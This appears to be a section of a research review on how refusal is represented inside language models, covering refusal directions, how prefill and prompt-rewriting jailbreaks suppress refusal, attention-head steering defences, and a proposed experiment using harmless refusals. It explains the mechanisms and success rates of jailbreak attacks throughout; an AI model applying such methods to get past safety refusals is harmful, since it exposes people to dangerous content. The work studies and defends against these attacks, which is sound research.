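More than one direction controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found several that control refusal independently, as well as cones in which every direction controls it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B,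 the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusal. Removing the safety direction suppressed most safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

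The direction r therefore works well for controlling refusal but is less reliable for measuring it. Low activation along r after a constraining prefix wouldn't prove that the model had no remaining tendency to refuse.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Because chat models refuse most harmful requests, the difference r reflects both the harmfulness of a request and the model's readiness to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* separated the two by adding harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, while at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. Deleting the template tokens after the request also made refusals much rarer, which may partly explain why some models refuse less often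 when given raw text.

The researchers then asked models whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Shifting the activations for a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Shifting them along the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No", and the researchers took this to mean that the model's judgement had not changed. However, a shift towards refusal could itself favour the word "No", which weakens this evidence. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader questioned whether "No" counted as a refusal, and one of the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may only elicit refusal words.

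Yeo and colleagues found that recognising harm helps to cause refusal. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of the relevant features were specific to certain kinds of harm, while others appeared for every kind and were more closely tied to refusal. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma-2-2B and 51% in Llama-3.1-8B. Suppressing random sets with 100 times as many features reduced it by 5% and 19%.

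An attack could interfere with either step. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of attack that rewrite the prompt. Giving the model a persona left the harm signal intact but suppressed the refusal signal. Rephrasing the request did the reverse, and disguising it as code suppressed both. Once the model was writing its harmful answer, the harm signal returned after all three attacks, though more weakly after the code disguise. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the harm as it writes the answer, but too late to stop.

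They then fine-tuned models so that the harm and refusal signals rise together, both at the prompt and during the answer. The average attack success rate fell to less than a quarter of its original level in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They tested only prompt-based attacks, so the results don't show whether the method withstands a prefill.

### Harm recognised before the prefill

The most detailed internal study of prefills is Kwon's *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026). A short affirmative prefill reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals of 100 harmful AdvBench requests from 100 to 3. Kwon identified refusals by matching phrases, but also examined a sample of 50 replies. In that sample, 48 replies were not refusals, and 45 of those 48 contained coherent harmful content.

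A linear probe at the last token of the prompt gave the harmful requests that the model went on to answer an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. The prefill could not have lowered this score, because it comes after the prompt and each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones. Kwon's measurements were needed to show that the harm representation was strong in the first place. It was similarly strong in three other small models from three developers.

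The probe responds to more than alarming words. Its average score was only 0.21 on the XSTest requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. But it averaged only 0.49 on XSTest's truly unsafe requests, so it is partly tuned to the style of AdvBench. The model's refusals also depended mainly on harm. It refused every harmful request without alarming words, but also 59% of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

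With the full prefill, the model answered almost every request, so the harm score could not predict which ones it wouldn't answer. Kwon therefore tried a milder opening that only acknowledged the question. The model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the rest. The harm score partly predicted which it refused, with an AUC of 0.63 at a middle layer and 0.72 at the best layer. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused request has a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 means no predictive value. Prompt length and the number of alarming words barely predicted refusal.

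One would expect this if harm and the prefill pushed the model in opposite directions and the full prefill was too strong. The evidence is modest, though. With 70 requests, an AUC of 0.63 is slightly less than two standard errors above chance, and choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates the 0.72.

### Restoring refusal after a prefill

Kwon next tested whether strengthening the harm signal during the prefill and the next 18 tokens of the answer would bring refusal back. One version added the harm direction to the activations. Another added the average difference in activations between runs where the model refused and runs with the prefill. This difference contains much more information than a single direction.

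| Where Kwon changed the activations | Refusals, harm direction | Refusals, full difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% | about 0% |
| One token at the onset | 9% | 13% |
| First half | 42% | 74% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% | not reported |
| Whole stretch | 41% | 78% |

The first half is as effective as the whole, which fits shallow alignment. But the first half also contains the prefill, followed by only about seven generated tokens. When Kwon added the harm direction to the generated tokens alone, refusal returned in at most 3% of cases. How far into the answer the change occurs therefore doesn't fully explain the difference between 42% and 6%. The harm signal seems to need to cover both the prefilled words and several tokens after them.

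Part of the recovery also came from disturbing the model. In a related test, adding the harm direction restored refusal in 48% of cases, while random directions of the same size restored it in an average of 14%. Replacing the entire vector at the start of the answer restored refusal in every case, whether the new vector came from a harmful or a harmless request. Kwon sensibly discounts this last result as evidence about harm. It is still relevant to the constraint explanation, because it suggests that the model would have refused as soon as anything broke the continuation.

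The full difference passed a stricter check, in which random vectors of equal size restored no refusals. It raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%. The rise should have been larger if the difference merely carried the words of the refusals from which Kwon calculated it.

Kwon also varied the prefill. Adding the harm direction restored refusal in 86% of cases when the prefill was a one-word agreement, but in only 6 to 12% when it was a longer promise of detailed steps. This is the closest the study comes to testing different degrees of constraint. The longer prefill probably leaves fewer plausible continuations, but the two also differ in content and length, and Kwon did not measure entropy after either one.

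The same study gives reason for caution about signals read in the middle of an answer, such as those in the work of Chua and colleagues, because these signals reflect the words at that position as well as any judgement of the request. At the first position of the answer, the reading along the harm direction was 2.80 without a prefill and 0.22 with one. A harmless opening that promised a fun fact lowered the reading further, to −0.82, so the drop alone does not show that the prefill suppressed the harm signal.

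### Cutting attention to the prefill

A prefill could work by disabling something that safety training added, or by influencing the next words as any earlier text does. To find out which, Kwon blocked the attention heads from drawing on the prefill while the model generated its early tokens. As a control, Kwon blocked attention to other parts of the prompt that had received about as much total attention as the prefill.

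In the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, blocking attention to the prefill raised refusals from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% in the control. The share of replies with harmful instructions fell from 51% to 18%. Blocking attention only later in the answer had almost no effect.

The comparison with base models is the most informative part:

| Base model | Harmful content, attention intact | Attention to prefill blocked | Equal attention blocked elsewhere |
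|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 30% | 66% |

A base model has no trained refusal for the prefill to disable, yet its harmful continuation depends on the prefill in the same way. Kwon concludes that the prefill works mostly through ordinary conditioning on text, in which the model continues to attend to the opening and writes what would normally follow. Safety training affects what happens once that influence weakens. When blocking attention made the compliant continuation less likely, about 24% of the lost probability went to refusal words in the chat model, compared with 3% in the base model. This roughly matches the log-odds model introduced earlier, in which training boosts refusal but a sufficiently unfavourable context can outweigh that boost.

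Kwon's block can't explain everything the prefill does, because it comes too late to affect the first generated token, which is determined by the vector at the last prefilled token. The block also did not turn every harmful answer it prevented into a refusal. When it covered the whole answer in the small chat model, harmful content fell from 51% to 3%, but refusals rose only from 3% to 29%. Reducing the text's influence therefore doesn't always make a model refuse, which is another reason to count the two outcomes separately.

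### Safety heads and continuation heads

Deng and colleagues looked for individual attention heads behind the effect of their relocated suffix, which drew far more harmful answers after the user's turn than inside it. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that swaps the output of one head at a time between two runs. Here one run had the suffix in its safe position and the other had it after the turn. The score for a head is

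Δ = D(safe run, attacked run) − D(safe run, patched run)

where D is the KL divergence between the predictions. A high score means that patching the head moves the attacked model back towards its safe behaviour. That reading requires copying the head's safe activation into the attacked run, although the paper describes the swap the other way round. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, most heads made little difference, and the important ones were mainly in layers 15–17 and 25–27 of the model.

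The researchers then switched off the ten highest-scoring heads one at a time. They called a head a safety head if harmful answers became more common without it, and a continuation head if they became less common. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat with three heads of one kind switched off or amplified fivefold.

| Requests | No change | Safety heads off | Safety heads × 5 | Continuation heads off | Continuation heads × 5 |
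|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 34.0% | 4.4% | 11.2% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 38.0% | 16.0% | 20.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 75.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 92.0% |

Switching off three random heads changed the rates by at most one percentage point. The two groups' opposite effects support the idea of a competition, as do similar results in Qwen2.5-7B.

Deng and colleagues grouped the heads by the effect of switching them off, so the columns that report this effect are not independent confirmation. Amplifying the heads is a better test. The name "continuation head" may also be too broad, because the experiments show that these heads promote harmful answers after this suffix, but not that they help the model finish ordinary sentences. With the heads switched off, the attack still succeeded on 11.2% of AdvBench requests, so they can't be its only cause.

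The size of the change matters too. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) scaled the output of heads that seemed important for compliance with attacks by 0.5, 1.5 or 2. The effects were weak and inconsistent, while removing the heads entirely had a much larger effect. A fivefold amplification is far outside that range and may push a model into states it never reaches on its own.

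Kwon found that removing any one of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B left its refusals intact. This may not rule out safety heads, because Kwon tested plain harmful requests, which the model always refused. If several heads contribute to refusal, losing one may not matter until an attack has brought the model close to complying. Deng and colleagues tested their safety heads in that situation.

#### The same heads, different jobs

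Deng and colleagues tested what the safety heads do by asking the models whether each AdvBench request was harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat identified 89.0% of the requests as harmful. It identified 51.5% with its safety heads off and 96.2% with them amplified fivefold. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching the heads off left the rate at 97.1%, while amplifying them lowered it to 44.6%.

The researchers infer that these heads mainly recognise harm in Llama and mainly produce refusals in Qwen. The Qwen result is ambiguous in the same way as the earlier yes-or-no test, because "No" here means that the request is harmless, but stronger refusal could also make "No" more likely. Still, the Llama result shows that recognition and refusal are more separate in some models than in others. A constraining context might override refusal in one model family and weaken the recognition of harm in another, but lead to the same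 harmful reply in both.

#### Steering by competition

Deng and colleagues turned the competition into a defence called Head Competition Steering. For each new token, the model runs three times: normally, with its safety heads amplified threefold, and with its continuation heads amplified threefold. Each run gives every possible token a score, and the software combines them:

score = normal + α × (safety − continuation)

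Suppose amplifying the safety heads raises the score of a refusal's first word by 0.5, amplifying the continuation heads lowers it by 0.5, and all other scores stay the same. With α = 3, the word's combined score rises by 3, which multiplies its odds by about 20.

Running the model three times per token takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also trained a copy to reproduce the steered probabilities in a single run, which is called distillation. They compared both versions with ordinary safety fine-tuning and with steering using random heads.

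| Method | Llama-2, JailbreakBench | Llama-2, MaliciousInstruct | Qwen2.5, JailbreakBench | Qwen2.5, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 58% | 36% | 68% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 8% | 10% | 18% | 11% |
| Steering, random heads | 24% | 53% | 30% | 67% |
| Steering, selected heads | 11% | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| Distilled steering | 9% | 12% | 8% | 5% |

The random heads had little effect, so the choice of heads matters. On Llama, ordinary fine-tuning reduced attacks about as much but damaged general ability more. Qwen's score on an instruction-following test fell from 72.5% to 59.2% after fine-tuning and to 61.6% with steering, but was 71.9% after distillation. The attack figures may be slightly optimistic, because Deng and colleagues chose α using the same two sets of requests. They did not report how often the steered models refuse harmless requests.

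### When only a letter will do

A multiple-choice test restricts the answer more severely than either of these studies does. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tested Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous questions that it usually refuses when it can answer freely. With only the answer options added to the prompt, the probability of a refusal's first word was about 0.5. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter reduced this to about 0.05. A sentence telling the model that the question was multiple-choice did not have this effect.

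In the paper's next test, removing the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letter lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to 0.65 and raised that of a refusal from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers had little effect on either. Producing the required letter and refusing therefore compete to some extent in this model. But most of the missing refusal probability did not return, and in Qwen3-8B none of it did.

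A prefill arrives after the model has processed the request, but the letter-format instruction is part of the prompt and can alter that processing before any answer begins. In Llama, the activations for multiple-choice questions had a similarity of about 0.035 to the refusal direction, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. For open-ended versions of questions that the model usually refused, the similarity was 0.11 to 0.12. The refusal signal thus seems to barely form in the multiple-choice format. The instruction also tells the model to write only a letter, so instruction-following could explain both the missing refusals and the narrow choice of answers.

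### Competition is not yet constraint

The experiments by Kwon and by Deng and colleagues make it unlikely that these attacks work only by hiding harm from the model. Their results are easier to explain as a competition between refusing and continuing the text, as are the continuation neurons and the delayed refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku described earlier. But blocking attention to a prefill removes its grammar, its agreement to the request and its mention of the topic together, so even the comparison with base models can't separate the effect of constraint from that of content.

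A test of constraint would also need prefixes that differ in how strongly they narrow the continuation. Deng and colleagues used a single suffix in two positions. Kwon tried six affirmative prefills, and the model refused 0% to 37% of requests, depending on the prefill. Entropy might have predicted some of that variation, but Kwon did not compare it with the refusal rates.

The models are another limitation. Deng and colleagues studied two 7-billion-parameter models, one from the Llama-2 generation, and limited replies to 32 tokens, which could hide later refusals. Kwon ran the full set of experiments only on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini, and the results already change somewhat in larger models. After the same prefill, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B still refused 24% of requests and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium refused 15%. Blocking early attention to the prefill in Qwen2.5-7B eliminated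 the harmful instructions but did not increase refusals, which stood at 20%.

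## A direct test of constraint as a predictor

No published study has used cloze entropy to predict refusal failure. Struppek et al. and Kim et al. each suggest a version of the constraint explanation, but neither team measured constraint.

The closest experiment concerns a different kind of rule. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B 2,500 harmless prompts with one expected answer, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. Rana also measured P₀, the word's probability without the prohibition. The model broke the rule in 5% of replies when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. The fitted curve is

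P(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds into a probability. At P₀ = 0.5, the formula gives 17%.

This resembles the constraint explanation, but P₀ measures how predictable one word is, not how constraining the whole prompt is. The closest equivalent for refusal is the reference model's probability of complying. Rana also tested only one model, took P₀ from that same model, and found that individual prompts varied widely around the curve. In 27% of the failures, the prohibition made the forbidden word more likely, perhaps because it named the word, a problem that training the rule into the model avoids.

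### Training a model to refuse a harmless topic

If a model refuses to discuss hot drinks, researchers can test how its refusals fail without writing anything harmful, and they can publish every prompt and reply. This is harder with harmful requests. Kwon, for example, released only counts, not the completions.

Models with harmless prohibitions already exist, but most avoid a word without refusing. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, trained three models never to write "purple". With the better of two training methods, all three avoided the word on every ordinary test question. When asked what red and blue make, one described a colour between the two. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes openly released models that give hints about a secret word but never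 state it. A stricter version in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) refuses much more often, so it suits this test better.

The experimenter could start with a model that follows instructions but has had no refusal training, then fine-tune it to refuse questions about hot drinks while still answering similar questions, such as ones about soup. Before any prefill, the model should refuse nearly all new questions about hot drinks.

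The starting model is then an almost ideal reference, because it differs from the tested model only in the added training. Even the wording of the refusals in that training can affect entropy. Kim and Kim found that the entropy of the first token was lower after training on stock refusal statements than after training on explanations alone, both for harmful requests and for harmless ones that resemble them.

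The experimenter can also control how far into an answer the refusal training extends. One copy of the model could learn to refuse only at the start, and another could learn to switch to refusing at many different points, as in Qi and colleagues' recovery training. If failures depend on position, most of the effect of prefill length should disappear in the second copy.

Training a model to refuse to discuss tea gives it no reason to classify tea as harmful, and a short fine-tuning run may produce weaker refusals than a developer's safety training. A positive result would therefore need to be repeated with harmful requests on ordinary safety-trained models.

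### Matched sets of openings

Each set contains three openings that differ in constraint and are as alike as possible otherwise. Here is one for the question "How do I make tea?", placed at the start of the model's answer:

| Constraint | Opening | Likely next words |
|---|---|---|
| High | Sure, tea is easy. To boil the water, first find the | kettle |
| Medium | Sure, tea is easy. To serve the guests, first find the | cups, teapot, tray |
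| Low | Sure, tea is easy. To begin the job, first find the | kettle, leaves, mug, recipe, time |

The constraint levels are guesses until people have completed the openings. All three openings are eleven words long, contain an agreement to help, mention tea and end with "first find the", much like the sentence triplets that share their last words. A refusal is equally ungrammatical after each, so the grammar of the next word can't explain a difference in failures.

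Grammar may still be what blocks a refusal. The experimenter can test this separately by adding the most likely noun and a full stop to each opening. The content barely changes, but a refusal can now follow naturally.

The openings should also be about equally likely under the reference model. If the low-constraint opening is stranger text, the model may treat it differently for that reason alone. The experimenter would measure the average surprisal of the tokens in each opening and discard sets in which it varies too much.

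Other properties have to vary between sets so that the analysis can estimate their effects. "Tea is very popular" removes the explicit agreement, and "Sure, this is easy" removes the name of the topic. A longer version could begin with a few neutral sentences. Combining three levels of constraint with two lengths, with or without agreement and with or without the topic, gives 24 openings per request. The properties are still not fully separated, because "To boil the water" begins to give instructions even without "Sure" and hints at tea without naming it.

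The experimenter should choose the openings before seeing any refusals. Similarly, when several candidate prompts for a word passed the checks, Rana picked one at random, because choosing by P₀ would have selected on the quantity under study. Stone and colleagues went further and had their design and analysis approved before they collected data.

### What to measure

People would see the question and an opening, then give the next word. With 40 requests, 24 openings per request and 100 answers per opening, this would require 96,000 answers, or 1,920 people completing 50 openings each. It would be cheaper to collect human answers for only some of the sets and check how well the reference models agree with them.

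In place of harmful requests, people would complete harmless versions that keep the sentence but change the topic. This could change the entropy, and running reference models on both versions can show by how much.

The test needs three measurements of the model's behaviour. The first is refusal mass at the next token, which is sensitive to small computational differences. When Rana ran the same prompts in different batches with low-precision arithmetic, next-token probabilities shifted by a median of 0.003 and by as much as 0.18. Noise like that could hide a refusal mass of 1%, so higher precision would be worth the extra computation.

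Refusal mass can also include replies that have nothing to do with the trained rule. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) found that first-token probabilities clearly separated refusals from other replies in small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. However, harmless requests with missing information, such as one to translate "the sentence below" with no sentence, produced probabilities close to those of refusals. An opening that looks broken might do the same. Testing similar openings about soup, which the model doesn't refuse to discuss, would show whether it does.

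The second measurement is whether the model refuses by the end of the sentence. Under Howard and colleagues' written rule, a refusal starts at the first clause that explicitly declines. A warning or a lecture doesn't count unless the model also says it won't help.

The third is the content of the full answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* sorts replies into leaks, refusals and others, and the same scheme works here. A reply that explains how to make the drink is a failure. A reply that adds "kettle", ends the sentence and then declines is a delayed refusal. If low entropy predicts delayed refusals but not failures, constraint only postpones refusal.

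The refusal signal in the model's internal activity is a rival predictor. Yang and colleagues, who developed the J-Anchor defence, analysed 572 prefilled answers from Llama-3.1-8B. At the end of the prefill, the signal averaged 0.72 when the attack succeeded and 1.66 when it failed. It might predict whether an attack fails better than entropy does, but constraint could also work by weakening the signal. If so, including both in one analysis would hide the effect of constraint. The main analysis should therefore leave the signal out.

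### Whose entropy?

Entropy calculated from one model describes that model's expectations, so one can object that it isn't a property of the text. The choice of model can change a scientific conclusion. Nair and Oh cite a case in which cloze probabilities suggested that predictable words speed up reading, rather than unpredictable words slowing it down. That conclusion changed when researchers analysed the same reading times with GPT-2's probabilities.

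Human norms don't fully answer the objection, because they depend on who completes the sentences. A better approach is to use several reference models from different developers and split the entropy into a shared part, which is the average across models, and each model's own part, which is its difference from that average. For example, if an opening's entropy is 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4 bits under four models, the shared part is 1.0 bits and the first model's own part is −0.4 bits. The analysis can include both parts.

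If the part shared across model families predicts failures, constraint behaves like a property of the text, at least across these models. If only the part specific to a family predicts them, the text's effect depends on that family's learned predictions. The constraint explanation could still be right in that case, but human cloze entropy would be a poor test of it.

### The regression

The main analysis is a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates how each property changes the log-odds of failure. If p is the probability that a reply is a failure, then

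ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁H + β₂L + β₃T + β₄A + β₅S + request + prefix + family

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | the starting level, when all the other terms are zero |
| H | entropy after the opening, in bits |
| L | length of the opening, in tokens |
| T | 1 if the opening names the topic, otherwise 0 |
| A | 1 if the opening agrees to help, otherwise 0 |
| S | average surprisal of the opening's own tokens |
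| request | how readily models answer this question after any opening |
| prefix | whatever else is particular to this opening |
| family | how readily this model family fails overall |

The β coefficients are fixed effects, which apply to all the data. The last three terms are random effects for request, prefix and family. The regression treats each request, prefix or family as a draw from a larger group and estimates how much the members of that group vary.

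Suppose β₁ is −0.5, so each additional bit of entropy lowers the log-odds of failure by 0.5. The strong German contexts that Stone and colleagues used averaged 1.76 bits less entropy than the weak ones, which would raise the log-odds by 0.88. If the model fails 20% of the time after the weak opening, its log-odds are −1.39. After the strong opening they are −0.51, a failure rate of 38%. The same change in log-odds would raise a 90% failure rate only to 96%, so the effect could easily go undetected in an experiment with very effective openings.

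Differences between requests may be larger than that. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fitted a similar regression to attacks by human testers and found that the effect of the prompt had a standard deviation of 1.92 in log-odds. If an average request fails 20% of the time, a request one standard deviation below it would fail 3.5% of the time, and a request one standard deviation above it would fail 63% of the time. Every request should therefore appear with all three levels of constraint.

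The prefix term is needed because repeated replies to the same opening are not independent. Rana drew 16 replies per prompt but calculated uncertainty by resampling prompts. If replies to one opening have a correlation of 0.5, 16 of them carry about as much information as 1.9 independent replies (16 / (1 + 15 × 0.5)). Adding openings would therefore reduce uncertainty much more than adding replies per opening.

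### Why six families are too few

The effect of entropy may differ between families, so the regression should also let β₁ vary by family. With six families, the average effect is easier to estimate than how much it varies among them.

Suppose the experimenter knew all six families' coefficients exactly, and they had an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If coefficients follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation across all families would run from 0.19 to 0.74. With the same average, constraint would make refusal more reliable (a coefficient above zero) in fewer than 1% of families at the lower end of that interval and in about a quarter at the upper end, and six families are too few to tell which is closer to the truth.

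Ecologists often face this problem when they have data from only a few sites. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, simulated plants on two to eight mountains. When the effect of temperature differed between mountains, estimates of that variation were still biased with eight mountains. They recommend at least eight groups, and cite rules of thumb of 10 to 20 in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology. Ignoring which mountain each plant came from was much worse, because the analysis then detected a nonexistent average effect in about 20% of the simulated datasets, and in about 80% when the mountains differed more, compared with the intended 5%.

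The evidence on the average effect is more reassuring. In the simulations in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, Gomes (2022) found no noticeable bias in estimates of this average even with three groups, although the simulated effect was the same in every group.

*Too long; didn't solve* (2026) modelled how prompt length affected failures in five language models and found that the effect varied very little between them. Because there were only five, the paper treats that result as a description of those models. A test of constraint with six families should likewise treat its result as a description of those families, and report each family's coefficient separately.

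### Predicting a family left out of the fit

A stricter check is to fit the regression to five families, predict failures in the sixth, and repeat until each family has been left out once. Models from the same family have to be left out together because they share training.

*A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* explains why the family term should be a random effect. A fixed effect applies only to the groups in the data, but a random effect allows predictions for a new group, using the average over groups. That average will be wrong for a family that refuses unusually often or rarely. The experimenter could correct the overall level with a few neutral openings from the new family and leave the coefficients unchanged.

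Surprisal can also score the predictions. Suppose a regression that includes entropy predicts a 38% chance of failure after some opening, while one without it predicts 20%. If the model fails, the surprisal is 1.4 bits for the first regression and 2.3 for the second. If it doesn't fail, the values are 0.7 and 0.3 bits. Entropy is useful if including it lowers the average surprisal over all replies in the held-out family.

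With only six tests, entropy could seem to help by chance. If it had an even chance of improving each prediction, it would improve all six 1.6% of the time and at least five 11% of the time. The tests also share most of their data, so even six successes would be weaker evidence than six independent ones.

### Errors by the judge

Judge models may make different errors for different model families. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels. On direct requests, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, where guessing would give 50%. These replies were unusually hard to judge because another judge had already flagged all of them as harmful. Using several judges might not help, since on some requests almost all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

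With human labels for a sample of replies, the experimenter can correct the measured rate. If the judge flags a share m of all replies, the estimated true rate is

(m + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where sensitivity is the share of real failures the judge catches and specificity the share of other replies it correctly passes. With m = 40%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, the estimate is 29%. With a specificity of 70%, it is 17%.

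Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that applying one model's correction to another can reverse a comparison. The denominator in the correction formula measures the judge's quality, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.18 when grading Gemma 3 and 0.53 when grading Qwen2.5. Each model family therefore needs its own human-labelled sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds that the confidence interval should include the uncertainty from that sample.

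The judge's errors could also vary with constraint, which would be worse for this experiment. Suppose the true failure rate is 20% after both weak and strong openings, and sensitivity is always 90%. If specificity is 90% after weak openings and 80% after strong ones, the measured rates are 26% and 34%. They differ by 0.38 in log-odds even though the true rates are equal. The human-labelled sample therefore has to cover all levels of constraint.

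In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) include the rater as a variable in the regression. In this test, a term for human or model rater would show whether the model judge is stricter than people overall, and an interaction between that term and entropy would show whether the difference changes with constraint. In the hot drinks experiment, people can safely read a large sample of the replies.

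### Results that would decide the question

In their pure forms, the three explanations predict different coefficients:

| Explanation | Entropy | Length | Topic and agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | failures rise as entropy falls | little effect | little effect |
| Position | little effect | failures rise with length | little effect |
| Content | little effect | little effect | failures rise if the opening names the topic or agrees |

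Prefill length can't capture the whole effect of position, because even a short prefill moves the model past its first tokens. Comparing a short, neutral prefill with no prefill would measure the effect of that initial move. If position is what matters, refusals should drop sharply even when the prefill barely constrains what follows.

The experimenter needs to define "little effect" before the experiment begins. Dubois and colleagues describe a common convention that treats effects between −0.18 and 0.18 in log-odds as too small to matter. An increase of 0.18 would raise a failure rate from 20% to 23%. The experimenter could apply this range to the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in entropy.

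The constraint hypothesis would be refuted if the whole 95% interval for that effect lay inside the range, or if failures clearly became rarer as entropy fell. It would be weakened if entropy predicted failures in the original data but did not improve predictions for the families left out.

A null result is informative only if the entropy measurements are reliable. Random error in a predictor pulls its coefficient towards zero, so a real effect could shrink into the range that counts as no effect. For example, if 80% of the measured variation in entropy were real, a true coefficient of −0.5 would appear as about −0.4.

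If entropy predicts failure, a second regression should add the reference model's log-odds of refusal. If the log-odds then predict failure well and the entropy coefficient falls to about zero, entropy predicted failure only because it is correlated with how implausible a refusal is.
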